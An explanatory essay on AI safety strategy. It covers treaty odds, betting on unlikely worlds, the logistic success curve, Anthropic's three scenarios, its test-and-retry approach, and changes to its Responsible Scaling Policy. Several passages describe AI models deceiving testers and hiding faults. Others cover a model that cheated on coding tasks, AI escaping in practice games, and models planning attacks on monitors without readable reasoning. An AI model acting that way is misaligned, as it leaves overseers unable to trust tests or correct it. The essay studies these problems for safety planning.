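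The estimates for Plan A are a 15% chance of catastrophe and a 48% chance that the treaty collapses or is seriously impaired. Even if every catastrophe followed such a breakdown, only about 31% of breakdowns would end in catastrophe. Yet Kokotajlo thinks AI would more likely than not turn on people under present racing conditions. The two estimates may come from different analyses, but they are consistent only if many breakdowns are mild or a failed treaty leaves the world much safer than no treaty would.

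Kokotajlo expects a failed treaty to leave the world no worse off, and perhaps better, because scientists would know more about alignment and the public would be better prepared. Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, has raised what he calls the "dry tinder" problem. The world would keep building chips during the slowdown, so if the agreement collapsed, countries could race with far more computing power than they had at the start. Kokotajlo agrees they might have 10 or even 100 times as much.

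That is why the plan makes the new chips easy to destroy. The United States might build its data centers in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war. Each side might also hold a switch that disables the other's chips. Friedman thinks these arrangements could make a crisis worse. Countries can hide nuclear missiles well enough for some to survive a first attack, but these data centers would be exposed on purpose. A government that feared losing its data centers might strike first, or respond to a false alarm. Friedman also doubts that Canada and Mongolia would agree to host them.

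The proposal to dismantle the chip industry has an advantage here. Its supporter estimates that a new race would take 10 to 20 years of rebuilding to become dangerous, and governments could use those years to revive the agreement. But the cost would be enormous, and the world would go without most of the benefits expected from Plan A.

### Whether governments would agree

According to 80,000 Hours, as of July 2026 the authors gave Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. Friedman cites individual authors' estimates of 3–15%. Kokotajlo thinks a major deal with China, a significant slowdown of companies and complete openness about research are all unlikely, with openness probably the least likely. Overall, he thinks people will not solve the problems in time.

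Friedman's main objection is that the United States and China may both fear uncontrolled AI and still want different agreements. Plan A would give Chinese companies American algorithms and time to catch up, which makes it attractive to China and hard for the United States to accept. A deal that preserved a large American lead would look to China like an attempt to hold it back. Better monitoring does not solve this problem, because detecting violations does not give a country a reason to keep complying.

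He also objects to treating the United States as one person who makes good decisions. Private companies own the laboratories and data centers, Congress controls spending, courts can block a president's orders, and the Senate must consent to formal treaties. A president who wins an election on AI still needs all of them to cooperate, so the scenario's single American choice is a long series of choices by different people.

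Kokotajlo replies that China probably already obtains American algorithms, because security at the companies is poor, and that the United States would keep its lead in computing power. He thinks China may want an agreement once its leaders realize they won't catch up. The United States is probably harder to convince, since the country that is ahead has more reason to think things are going well.

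He also thinks people are bad at predicting what governments will do in a crisis. The Trump administration opposed nearly all AI regulation, then used export controls to stop the deployment of a Claude model. The United States and the Soviet Union became allies only after Hitler invaded the Soviet Union. These examples show that governments can change course quickly, but the next change may not be toward a careful treaty.

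The group's practice games support the same conclusion. In about 100 games, players have often had the United States and China agree to switch off their data centers, but usually only after a superintelligent AI had escaped. About ten games started with the two countries already agreeing in principle to something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. The games are better evidence about politics than about alignment, because the person who plays the AI decides whether it is aligned.

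Marius Hobbhahn first thought that "too many low probability things" would have to go right for the plan to work. He then decided that this showed how hard the problem is, and that the plan was the best available. Greenblatt adds that monitoring and openness would help a great deal even if governments did the rest badly. If he is right, the plan is worth more than its chance of full adoption suggests. But a partial version would still have to include openness, which Kokotajlo thinks is the part governments are least likely to accept.

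Since publication, Kokotajlo has changed his mind about the order of events and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before asking China to do the same. The request would be more convincing after the Americans had made some sacrifices themselves, and slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which build on American progress. China might catch up slightly in the meantime. But talks could take a long time, and Kokotajlo gives even odds that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, a year before the treaty in his scenario begins.

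## When it makes sense to act on a lucky assumption

Kokotajlo and his co-authors recommend Plan A even though they give it, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance. This isn't irrational, because it can make sense to work toward something unlikely, or to rely on an assumption that is probably false, if doing so would achieve enough in the lucky case and sacrifice little enough in the others.

### What an act is worth

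The standard way to value an act in decision theory is to multiply the probability of each possible world by the difference the act would make there, then add up the results. Here, that difference is the change in the chance of a good outcome.

Suppose alignment is either easy or hard, and a research group must choose between helping more companies use existing safety methods (Act A) and looking for new methods (Act B). The table shows the chance of a good outcome in each case, using invented numbers.

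| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Neither act | 60% | 2% |
| Act A | 80% | 3% |
| Act B | 65% | 12% |

If p is the probability that alignment is easy, the acts are worth

- Act A: 20p + 1(1 − p) points
- Act B: 5p + 10(1 − p) points

and Act A is better only if p is above 37.5%. At 40%, Act A adds 8.6 points and Act B adds 8. The group would then believe that alignment was probably hard, and should still choose the project that helps mostly if it is easy.

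Choosing A over B gains 15 points if alignment is easy and loses 9 if it is hard. In general, a bet that gains g points in the lucky world and loses c points in the unlucky one is worth making when the probability of the lucky world is above c/(c + g), which here is 9/24. Even a low probability can justify the bet if the gain is large enough relative to the loss.

The same rule can also favor working on unlucky worlds. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that if this works for AI, people will probably survive anyway. He concluded that those who want to reduce the danger should mostly work on the worlds where it fails, for instance because takeoff is too fast or AI systems hide their faults.

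Suppose an optimist is 90% sure that trial and error will work, and puts the risk of a takeover at 2% if it does and 80% if it doesn't. The overall risk is 9.8%, and 8 of those 9.8 percentage points come from the 10% chance that trial and error fails. So the confidence that led Garriga-Alonso to quit AI safety work does not by itself show that little is left to do.

But people can't always reduce a large risk. In the same example, lowering the 80% to 79% would cut the overall risk by 0.1 percentage points, while lowering the 2% to 1.8% would cut it by 0.18. Wentworth's argument shows where most of the danger is, but researchers still have to ask where their work would reduce it.

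The value of success can also differ between worlds. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It tentatively estimates that a future without a takeover would be 30–50% more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because a few people are more likely to seize extreme power if AI arrives very soon. At the upper end of that range, reducing the takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as reducing it by 1.5 points in the 2027 case. A full comparison would also weight each case by its probability.

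Forethought finds it plausible that well-informed researchers and policymakers who can start work immediately would meet that condition. It is less hopeful about donors, because building organizations that can use a lot of money takes time. So two people may agree on how likely each future is and still be right to focus on different ones.

### Playing to your outs

Card players have a rule that when they would otherwise lose, they should play as if the card they need will come. *Playing Ahead, Playing Behind* (2015), an article from Magic: The Gathering's publisher, Wizards of the Coast, defines an "out" as a card or situation that a player needs to win. In its example, Craig Jones was far behind in a professional match when he drew a card that could either destroy his opponent's best creature or damage the opponent directly. Destroying the creature was the obvious move, but it would only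 have delayed his defeat. Jones used the card on the opponent instead, and then drew another that dealt the last three points of damage.

A player who can only recover by drawing one particular card should play as if it is coming, for example by holding back a creature to use afterward. If the card doesn't come, the player loses, which would have happened anyway. If it does, the player will probably win, but would probably still have lost after playing normally. In the terms used above, c is zero, so the threshold is also zero, and the player should make the bet however unlikely the card is.

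In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), Jeffrey Ladish recommended this attitude to people who are very pessimistic about AI. He recognized that life is more complex than Magic and that nobody can just wait for a card. Playing to one's outs might mean spending most of one's time looking for them, in alignment research, in recruiting talented people or in policies that would allow more time. Ladish said in the comments that he knew of no outs himself, but he was working on things that an out might require.

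Several commenters thought the comparison was misleading. Card players know what is in their decks, but nobody knows all the ways AI could go well. Someone who plays to the outs they can think of may spoil others that they haven't noticed. One commenter noted that the out may be that the next few turns are less terrible than expected. The best policy is then to play sensibly in general, which is nearly the opposite of staking everything on one card. Another doubted that the rule would work for a large group, because a hundred people pursuing different outs could get in one another's way.

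A 2026 *FAQ* by the LessWrong writer TsviBT applies the rule to a real decision. TsviBT wants to speed up reprogenetics, genetic technology that would let parents have children with higher expected intelligence, among other things. Some of those children might eventually solve alignment or find another way to prevent disaster. They would need 15 or 20 years to grow up, so the project is almost useless if dangerous AI arrives sooner. TsviBT thinks alignment is too hard to solve quickly and sees slow AI progress as one of the few situations in which people could still prevent disaster.

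The calculation assumes the same chance of dangerous AI each year. If reprogenetics would make the world safe in year 40 instead of year 50, its benefit is the chance that such AI arrives in the ten years between.

| Chance of dangerous AI each year | Chance that it first arrives between years 40 and 50 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5.2% |
| 10% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 0.01% |

The first two rows are TsviBT's. In the first, dangerous AI probably arrives within 14 years, but work that helps only after 40 years still lowers the risk by 5 percentage points. The third row shows how quickly the benefit disappears. Someone who expects fully automated AI research as soon as Kokotajlo does would probably see little reason here to start such slow work, unless they also expected governments to impose a long pause. TsviBT notes that bringing a long-term solution forward by one year helps as much as making a pause last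 one year longer.

The *FAQ* also asks whether a reader would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working on the *FAQ*'s own topic. If nearly everyone is preparing for the most likely scenario, one more person may accomplish more by preparing for a neglected one. A project can therefore make sense for one person even if it would be a mistake for the whole field to pursue it.

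Card players who are winning should instead assume bad luck, and the same rule suits people who are optimistic about AI. Wizards of the Coast advises winning players to think about what the opponent could draw and guard against it. A player who will win unless the opponent draws a particular card loses little by assuming that it is coming. Likewise, an AI developer that is 90% sure its model is aligned should act in many ways as though it were not, as long as the precautions have few drawbacks.

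### The warning against comfortable improbabilities

Ladish was replying to a mostly serious essay that Yudkowsky published on April Fools' Day 2022. In it, an imagined person with a clever scheme asks whether to act as if it will work, since otherwise everyone is dead, and Yudkowsky answers no.

Yudkowsky pointed out that people who suppose an unwelcome fact is false, because they would be doomed if it were true, seldom stop at one assumption. They reason the same way each time they meet another unwelcome fact. After five such assumptions, each with a 30% chance of being right, they are planning for a world with a probability of about 0.2%. He thought this argument could justify risking everything on an improbable assumption only once, and that people who use it usually don't count how many assumptions they have made.

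People who act on a lucky assumption stop preparing for the world they expect. Yudkowsky thought that if humanity survived, it would be because people had kept dealing with the real situation until something turned out easier than they had believed, and were then ready to take advantage of it. Someone who has relied entirely on one lucky development will probably be unprepared for a different one.

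He also discounted first impressions heavily. In a field this new, he wrote, a scheme that seems to have a 40% chance of working has none in practice, and one that even he thought would definitely work might have a 50% chance. He compared alignment with rocketry and computer security, where surprises usually make the job harder, but he had no data from which to calculate such a large discount. If he is right, the value-of-action rule stays the same, but people should use a much lower probability in it.

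Assuming a fact means setting its probability to 100% and ignoring every world where it is false. In the example of Acts A and B, if the true chance of easy alignment is 10%, Act A adds 2.9 points on average and Act B adds 9.5. A group that assumes easy alignment will instead credit Act A with 20 points and Act B with 5. It will choose Act A and give up more than two-thirds of the good it could have expected from Act B.

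Jones and other card players also pretend that the good card will come. This still leads them to the right answer, because nothing they do matters if the card doesn't come. People working on AI are rarely in that position.

The two sides largely agree on strategy. Ladish wrote that his strategy was identical to Yudkowsky's and that only the mindset differed. Both want people to keep honest probabilities in mind, look for real opportunities, and be ready to use them. Ladish also distinguished comfortable improbabilities from things that must work for people to survive. He thought it reasonable to work on one necessary part of a plan even if the other parts would probably not come together in time.

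Suppose a plan needs three parts, and there is a 20% chance that other people will supply two of them. A researcher who raises the chance of the third from 10% to 40% raises the plan's chance of success from 2% to 8%. The researcher accounts for the low chance of getting the other two parts instead of assuming they will arrive, and the work is still worthwhile.

The remaining disagreement is about psychology. Ladish found talk of dying demotivating, and reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost motivation after hearing from Yudkowsky that every plan would fail. One commenter worried that "outs" would appeal to people because it was less depressing, but wouldn't direct them to anything useful. Neither side had more than anecdotes, and the better slogan may well differ from person to person.

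### The logistic success curve

How much effort AI safety deserves depends partly on how likely success already is. MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a dialogue by Yudkowsky, illustrates this with a company that wants to build drones that buy and sell goods. Its leader doesn't take security seriously. An investor suggests that a little advice might be very valuable if it raised the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10%. A security expert replies that improvements multiply the odds rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against success are 1,000,000 to 1, advice that improves them fivefold leaves them at 200,000 to 1, and the chance of success still rounds to 0.0%.

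The odds of success are p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of success, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Adding one unit of log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. How much this changes the probability depends on the starting probability.

| Chance of success before | After adding one unit of log-odds | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 23% | 13 |
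| 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 90% | 96% | 6 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.6 |

On a graph, these probabilities form the S-shaped curve that Karnofsky also had in mind. One unit of improvement adds nearly 14 times as many percentage points at 50% as at 1%. The drone expert's fivefold improvement is useless at a million to one, but it would raise a project's chance of success from 15% to about 47%.

Much of the disagreement about effort comes from where people think they are on the curve. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that doubling humanity's chance of survival would take it from 0% to 0%. He had worked hardest when he thought the chance was around 50%, partly burning himself out, and was now trying a little less hard. To keep people motivated, he proposed measuring progress in log-odds, which he called "dignity", because a given improvement counts the same on that scale even when the chance is near zero. In *Success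 without dignity*, Karnofsky placed humanity much farther up the curve. He and Yudkowsky could agree about how much a project improved the odds and still disagree about whether it was likely to save anyone.

People who are almost certain of success are also on a flat part of the curve. A developer who puts the chance at 99% has about as little to gain from a small improvement as a pessimist who puts it at 1%.

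If all available projects add to the log-odds of the same world, they all look less valuable near the bottom of the curve, but their ranking stays the same. The curve then affects how much to sacrifice for AI safety compared with other goals. Even so, raising the chance that humanity keeps control by 1.7 percentage points would be worth a great deal. Yudkowsky offered the curve as a common pattern, and no one has measured whether safety work adds a constant amount to the log-odds. A single discovery could move the world a long way up the curve at once.

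Most people are also unsure where they are on the curve. If someone thinks their chance of success is equally likely to be 1% or 50%, one unit adds 1.7 points in the bad case and 23 in the good one, an average of about 12. That is about half of what one unit would add if their chance were known to be 25.5%, the average of the two. More than nine-tenths of the expected benefit comes from the good case, so an undecided person has reason to play to their outs by concentrating on work that would help if the situation is better than it looks, while still treating both cases as equally likely.

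### A plan or a playbook

In June 2023 Karnofsky answered people who had asked what the plan was for avoiding a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He preferred to speak of a "playbook", a collection of measures that each improve the odds. People can try many of them and do more of whatever is working. He used "plan" for situations like starting a company, where failure is the default and success requires several things that will not happen by themselves.

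| Measure | What a little success would do | What great success would do |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Make it harder for models to earn high scores by deceiving people | Produce a cheap method that works even for AI far beyond human ability |
| Safety standards and monitoring | Make it embarrassing and expensive to release a model that nobody can show to be safe | Give governments rules to copy and enforce abroad |
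| A careful and successful AI company | Pay for safety work and set practices that rivals can imitate | Give a lead of several months for research by AI systems |
| Information security | Make theft of a powerful model slow and unreliable | Possibly contain even misaligned AI, though he called this far-fetched |

Karnofsky liked these measures because each would help even if people badly neglected the others. Voluntary standards, for example, might have loopholes and no penalties, but a company that abandoned them would still face bad publicity and unhappy employees. He thought most people could choose the measure that suited them personally. That would be bad advice for a plan with four essential steps, because somebody would have to make sure all four got done.

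Suppose the chance of success starts at 20%, and each of four measures would multiply the odds by 1.5. One measure raises the chance to 27%, two to 36%, three to 46% and all four to 56%. If a plan instead requires all four, the first three achieve nothing without the last.

The playbook also depends on luck, because it assumes a fair starting chance of success. If that chance were 0.1%, the same four measures together would raise it to about 0.5%. Karnofsky acknowledged that people who think the starting odds are very low need something more like a plan. So the disagreement over whether to use a plan or a playbook is the same as the disagreement about the curve.

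A playbook may also make it harder to notice that things are going badly. The security expert in MIRI's dialogue says business plans always turn out wrong but are still worth writing, because writing one shows whether success is possible at all, which assumptions to test first and which results should cause alarm. A list of generally helpful measures might not do any of this. The plans Dickens wants in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* would at least state which condition each measure relies on.

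### Hoping, betting and preparing

People who talk about relying on luck often confuse hoping, betting and preparing. Hoping for something means wanting it to be true, which need not change what anyone does. Betting on it means choosing an act that helps if it is true but does serious damage if it is false. Preparing for it means being able to use it if it happens, while giving up little if it never does.

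Suppose a developer's next model might be aligned. The gains and losses, which are again invented, are changes in the chance of a good outcome, measured in percentage points.

| Attitude | What the developer does | Gain if the model is aligned | Cost if it is not | Worth doing if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoping | Nothing different | 0 | 0 | – |
| Preparing | Gets research tasks ready for a trustworthy model | 8 | 0.5 | 6% |
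| Betting | Removes the safeguards and hands over its research | 12 | 20 | 62.5% |

Preparing makes sense even for a developer who thinks the model is probably misaligned. Betting is better than doing nothing if the developer is more than 62.5% confident that the model is aligned, but it is better than preparing only above 83%. A developer who is 70% confident would gain about 2 points from betting and more than 5 from preparing. Comparing a bold plan only with doing nothing can therefore make the plan look wiser than it is.

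Karnofsky gave a good example of preparation. He argued that the more work people have already done on a line of alignment research, the easier it will be for safe, roughly human-level AI to take it over. This could matter especially for the study of models' internal workings, where a huge number of AIs might be able to do useful research. The existing work would also have some value if no such AI ever appeared. Yudkowsky's advice to be ready for an unexpected hope is also preparation, but for a fact that nobody can identify yet.

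Preparation can sometimes take a lot of time. Researchers who spend years writing tasks for a trustworthy AI are not spending those years on methods for catching an untrustworthy one. Once preparation takes up most of a field's time, its researchers are betting that the AI will be trustworthy.

### Bets that do harm in unlucky worlds

The mildest harm is wasted effort. In the example of Acts A and B, a group that wrongly bets on easy alignment forgoes 9 points but does not make the world worse.

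A bet does more damage when it hides the evidence that it is failing. Wentworth describes a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, and the software fails silently. He thinks training AI on human approval works similarly, because it fixes some faults and teaches the model to hide others from the people who rate it. If such training generalizes as intended, it is a cheap and useful method. If it doesn't, developers lose the warning signs they need to change course. Anthropic created a mild example of this problem when it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases like the company's own blackmail tests.

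Some bets are also hard to reverse. Leaded gasoline made engines run more smoothly, and its effects on people became clear only after decades of widespread use. Wentworth uses it to show how a product can pass every practical test and still do great harm. Governments could eventually remove lead from fuel, but a developer that has handed its research to a misaligned AI may be unable to undo that decision.

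The greatest danger may come from pessimists, because people who expect to lose have the least reason to avoid risks. Wizards of the Coast's advice to a losing player who sees no way to win is to make the game as complicated as possible, in the hope that something unexpected will happen. This is harmless in a card game, but doing the same with AI would put everyone else at risk too, including people who think things are going fairly well.

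Suppose a drastic political gamble would leave humanity with a 10% chance of a good outcome, whatever the chance was before. A pessimist who puts the present chance at 2% sees a gain of 8 percentage points, while someone who puts it at 50% sees a loss of 40. If the pessimist admits a one-in-five chance that the other person is right, the pessimist's own estimate of the present chance averages 11.6%. That is higher than the 10% the gamble offers, so the pessimist should consider it a mistake too.

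Ladish considered most crazy or violent plans stupid and unlikely to work, and did not think playing to one's outs justified them. A commenter was less reassured, since it is much easier to do great damage than to solve alignment. Advice that leads most readers to do something useful could still do harm overall if it persuades a few that only a desperate plan is left.

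## Anthropic's three scenarios and plans that change with the evidence

A developer can try to find out how hard alignment is and change its plans as it learns more, rather than bet on the answer. Anthropic announced such a strategy in March 2023, around the time it began to deploy its Claude models.

### Three scenarios

Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that making advanced AI safe could be anything from very easy to impossible. It divided this range into three scenarios.

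| Scenario | What is true | Anthropic's main job |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods, such as training on human feedback, are already largely enough | Speed up beneficial uses, and help with misuse, automation and shifts in power |
| Intermediate | A catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it | Identify the dangers, then find and spread safe ways to train AI |
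| Pessimistic | People cannot control a system that is broadly more capable than they are | Gather evidence of this and "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions prevent the development of dangerous AI |

Anthropic aimed its effort mainly at the intermediate scenario, where safety research was most likely to change the outcome, though nobody chooses which scenario is true. In the optimistic scenario, a catastrophe is unlikely whatever Anthropic does. In the pessimistic one, research will not make AI safe, and only not building it can help. Anthropic also mentioned a "near-pessimistic" case, in which people might halt AI progress while they worked on safety.

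Anthropic wanted better ways to make AI systems safe and to measure how safe they are. Measurement is useful in all three scenarios because it could show that a safe system is safe, or persuade others that nobody knows how to build one.

The scenarios are hard to tell apart. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic ones might look optimistic until very powerful AI exists, since a system good at deception can pass the same tests as an aligned one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gives the optimistic scenario a 30% chance, the intermediate one 50% and the pessimistic one 20%. Its next model would pass every test 90% of the time in the optimistic scenario, 30% in the intermediate one, where faults usually show, and 90% in the pessimistic one, where the model hides them. If the model passes, the chance of the optimistic scenario rises to 45%, but the chance of the pessimistic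 one also rises, to 30%, while the intermediate one falls to 25%.

Anthropic hoped to tell the two extreme scenarios apart using mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity. In the same example, an inspection that caught four out of five deceptive models and cleared all the others would cut the 30% chance that a model is deceptive to about 8% if it passed. Anthropic called this research a "big, risky bet", so its plan for finding out which scenario it was in also relied partly on luck.

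Anthropic wrote that because the signs of a pessimistic scenario might be sudden and hard to spot, it should always act as though it might be in one unless it had sufficient evidence that it was not, but it did not define sufficient evidence. Its chief executive made a similarly open-ended promise more than three years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he believes people can build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build it. He is right about the intermediate scenario, but in the pessimistic one building carefully does not help, and the choice that matters is whether to build at all.

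### Assumptions and signposts

Planners outside AI have a general method for situations like this. RAND's summary of Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organization's leaders had forgotten they were making. The book sets out five steps for dealing with such assumptions.

1. List the assumptions behind the plan.
2. Pick out those that are both "load-bearing", so that the plan would need major changes without them, and vulnerable, so that some plausible event could make them false.
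3. Choose signposts, or warning signs that such an assumption is failing.
4. Take shaping actions, which help to keep the assumption true.
5. Take hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Dewar wanted planners to face their uncertainties explicitly and honestly, which they can do without agreeing on any probabilities. He was not trying to calculate how likely a plan is to succeed.

The steps a planner can take depend on whether an assumption is about a fact or a choice. In an example from the training company Mind Tools, nobody can change the weather, but anyone who needs a table can phone well in advance. Shaping works only on assumptions that somebody can influence, so a planner can only watch and hedge against the rest. Hedges resemble the separate routes that Dickens wants companies to prepare, except that a hedge may only limit the damage.

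### Keeping reasoning readable

Several hopeful accounts assume that people will be able to learn what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. This assumption is a good test of the method because whether it holds depends on both facts about models and people's choices.

Some plans depend more than others on the assumption that researchers can learn what a model is thinking by reading its written reasoning. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* would probably fail without it, since researchers there find an alignment method by reading models' thoughts. A plan that uses written reasoning only to make other checks more effective could still work without it. The assumption is clearly vulnerable, because some of the newest models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and a model's written account may leave out what drove its behavior.

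| Step | What a developer could do |
|---|---|
| Signposts | Measure how well each new model does on hard problems when it may not write anything down, and how often its written reasoning explains what it then does |
| Shaping | Keep designs in which long reasoning has to pass through ordinary language, avoid rewarding reasoning for looking good, and check whether each change to the training makes it less informative |
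| Hedging | Develop ways to inspect internal activity, and limit what a model can access so that safety does not depend on reading its thoughts |

One developer can do most of this for its own models without a treaty. It can't control how much performance it would lose by keeping reasoning readable, or whether its competitors will accept the same loss. A voluntary norm might be enough if the loss is small, but if it is large, the first developer to give up readable reasoning gains an advantage, which will put pressure on the others to follow.

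The signposts will help only if the developer decides in advance what result would count as failure. Written reasoning will probably become a little less readable with each model, and each small decline is easy to excuse. A developer could decide, for example, to stop relying on a model's written reasoning in safety arguments once the model can plan a serious attack on its monitors without writing anything down. The hedges would have to be ready by then, and tools for inspecting a model's internal activity take years to develop.

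### Test, rewind and retry

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay from 2025, describes how a developer can respond to evidence when training a single model. The name refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The developer trains a model of roughly human-expert ability as well as it can, then audits it with many methods. If it sees signs of misalignment, it looks for the cause, returns to an earlier stage of training, changes something and tries again. It deploys the model only when the signs have stopped, and keeps monitoring it afterward. If attempts keep failing in the same way, the developer changes plans and explains as well as it can why alignment looks too hard.

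The author doubts that anyone will soon understand alignment well enough to predict which attempts will succeed. The strategy instead relies on ordinary training producing an aligned model within a reasonable number of attempts, and on a misaligned model being unable to get past about half a dozen good and largely independent checks. The author's example is Claude 3.7. Tests showed that partly trained versions cheated on coding tasks, and Anthropic adjusted the training, which reduced the cheating but did not eliminate it.

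Anthropic's record since then counts somewhat against the second assumption. The author wrote that there had been essentially no natural cases of misalignment that thorough testing before release clearly could not have caught. Anthropic's tests later missed the faults behind the break-ins of 2026. Better tests might have caught them, so the claim could still be true. But it isn't very reassuring if a company with a large testing program can fail to run the right tests.

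Repeated attempts also weaken the tests by selecting for models that are good at passing them, as Harms warned about *AI 2027*. In the following example, an aligned model always passes and a misaligned one passes 1% of the time.

| Share of attempts that produce an aligned model | Average number of attempts until one passes | Chance that the passing model is misaligned | Chance of five failures in a row |
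|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1% | 3% |
| 1% | 50 | 50% | 90% |

The tests are equally good in both rows, but a passing model is far less trustworthy in the second. The developer doesn't know which row it is in, and the number of failures is one of the best clues. That is a strong reason to change plans after repeated failure, but the developer has to decide beforehand how many failures should trigger the change. The author thought a full set of excellent checks might still work after thousands of attempts, while two or three checks could fail after a few.

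Most warnings will also be less clear than a failed test. The author wants developers to react whenever a sign leads well-informed experts to think a model is less aligned than expected, or has a non-negligible chance of being severely misaligned. But the author also says these judgments must take account of competition, and that deeper investigation makes sense if other developers aren't already taking much greater risks. A developer in a close race would therefore investigate less, when it was probably also training its models more hastily.

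The author expects the whole approach to stop working for systems that reason far better than people, because alignment will be harder and such systems may get around the checks in ways no human tester thought of. The author hopes that by then aligned models of human-expert ability will be doing much of the safety research.

### How Anthropic's commitments changed

A developer that finds bad news must also be willing to act on it. A conditional commitment is a promise to take a stated measure if the developer observes a stated fact. It is meant to decide the response before money and competition make it hard to stop. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it planned to make such commitments, and it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September.

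According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would need, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the company might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

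The policy has changed many times since. The table lists the main changes through Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which includes a log of earlier versions.

| Version | Trigger | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | A model nears the next level of dangerous capability | Pause if the safeguards are not ready |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | A model reaches a capability threshold, with a new one for speeding up AI research; the ability to copy itself and survive independently now leads only to more tests and preparation | Do not train or deploy without adequate safeguards, but with fewer fixed requirements |
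| 2.1 (March 2025) | The AI research threshold becomes two: automating entry-level research, and dramatically speeding up progress | Much the same, but Anthropic no longer promises to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | AI research doubles the pace of progress, and a condition about competitors also holds | Delay if Anthropic is clearly ahead or its competitors are demonstrably careful |
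| 3.4 (July 2026) | The same, but only if progress also seems likely to accelerate further | Much the same |

Some changes were sensible responses to experience. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had finished its latest tests three days after a three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months because the shorter one encouraged rushed work. The threshold for AI research also needed a better definition. In the latest version, doubling the pace means making two years' expected progress in one. If more computing power and better algorithms would normally combine to produce a 9-fold increase in a year, a doubled pace would produce an 81-fold increase. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve that. In July, Anthropic added that it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI was just offsetting a slowdown from other causes.

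In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, Version 3.0 split this commitment into measures Anthropic would take by itself and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone.

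Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe. It does not promise to delay in a close race against a careless competitor, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

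Anthropic's reason is that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. This could well be true, but every leading company can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none of them stops. The new promise could help solve this problem if competitors made matching promises and could verify one another's safety. Until then, the promise makes Anthropic's restraint depend on its competitors.

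The burden of proof has also shifted. Version 2.0 required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough from the dangerous thresholds, so uncertainty counted in favor of caution. The newer promises to delay apply only if the company has clear evidence about its competitors, so uncertainty about them leaves it free to continue. Anthropic made this change as it was becoming less certain about its own models. Two weeks before version 3.0, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of its two AI research thresholds, for automating entry-level work, but wrote that this was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

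Holden Karnofsky, who had argued for a "playbook" in 2023 and now works at Anthropic, led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepted that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this. A commenter on the post recalled that Anthropic employees had told them, in almost every conversation on the subject, that the policy was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it.

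A promise that a company can rewrite still has some value, because rewriting it in public damages the company's reputation. That did not stop Anthropic from changing its promise. It is harder to say whether the old promise would have held if Anthropic had left it in place, since the company says the situation it feared, with one developer pausing while others raced on, had not yet arisen.

When Anthropic weakened its promise to stop, it also made outside scrutiny stricter. It must now publish risk reports every three to six months. If a report covers a model above the AI research threshold and leaves out important information, an outside reviewer must see the full version. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request such a review at any time. Anthropic also sets public, nonbinding safety goals. According to its *Frontier Safety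 Roadmap Updates*, it met one of them almost three months early. That goal was to find weaknesses in its biological weapons filters at least as well as the participants in its public reward program.

### A threshold met in advance

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors it had met the policy's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this.

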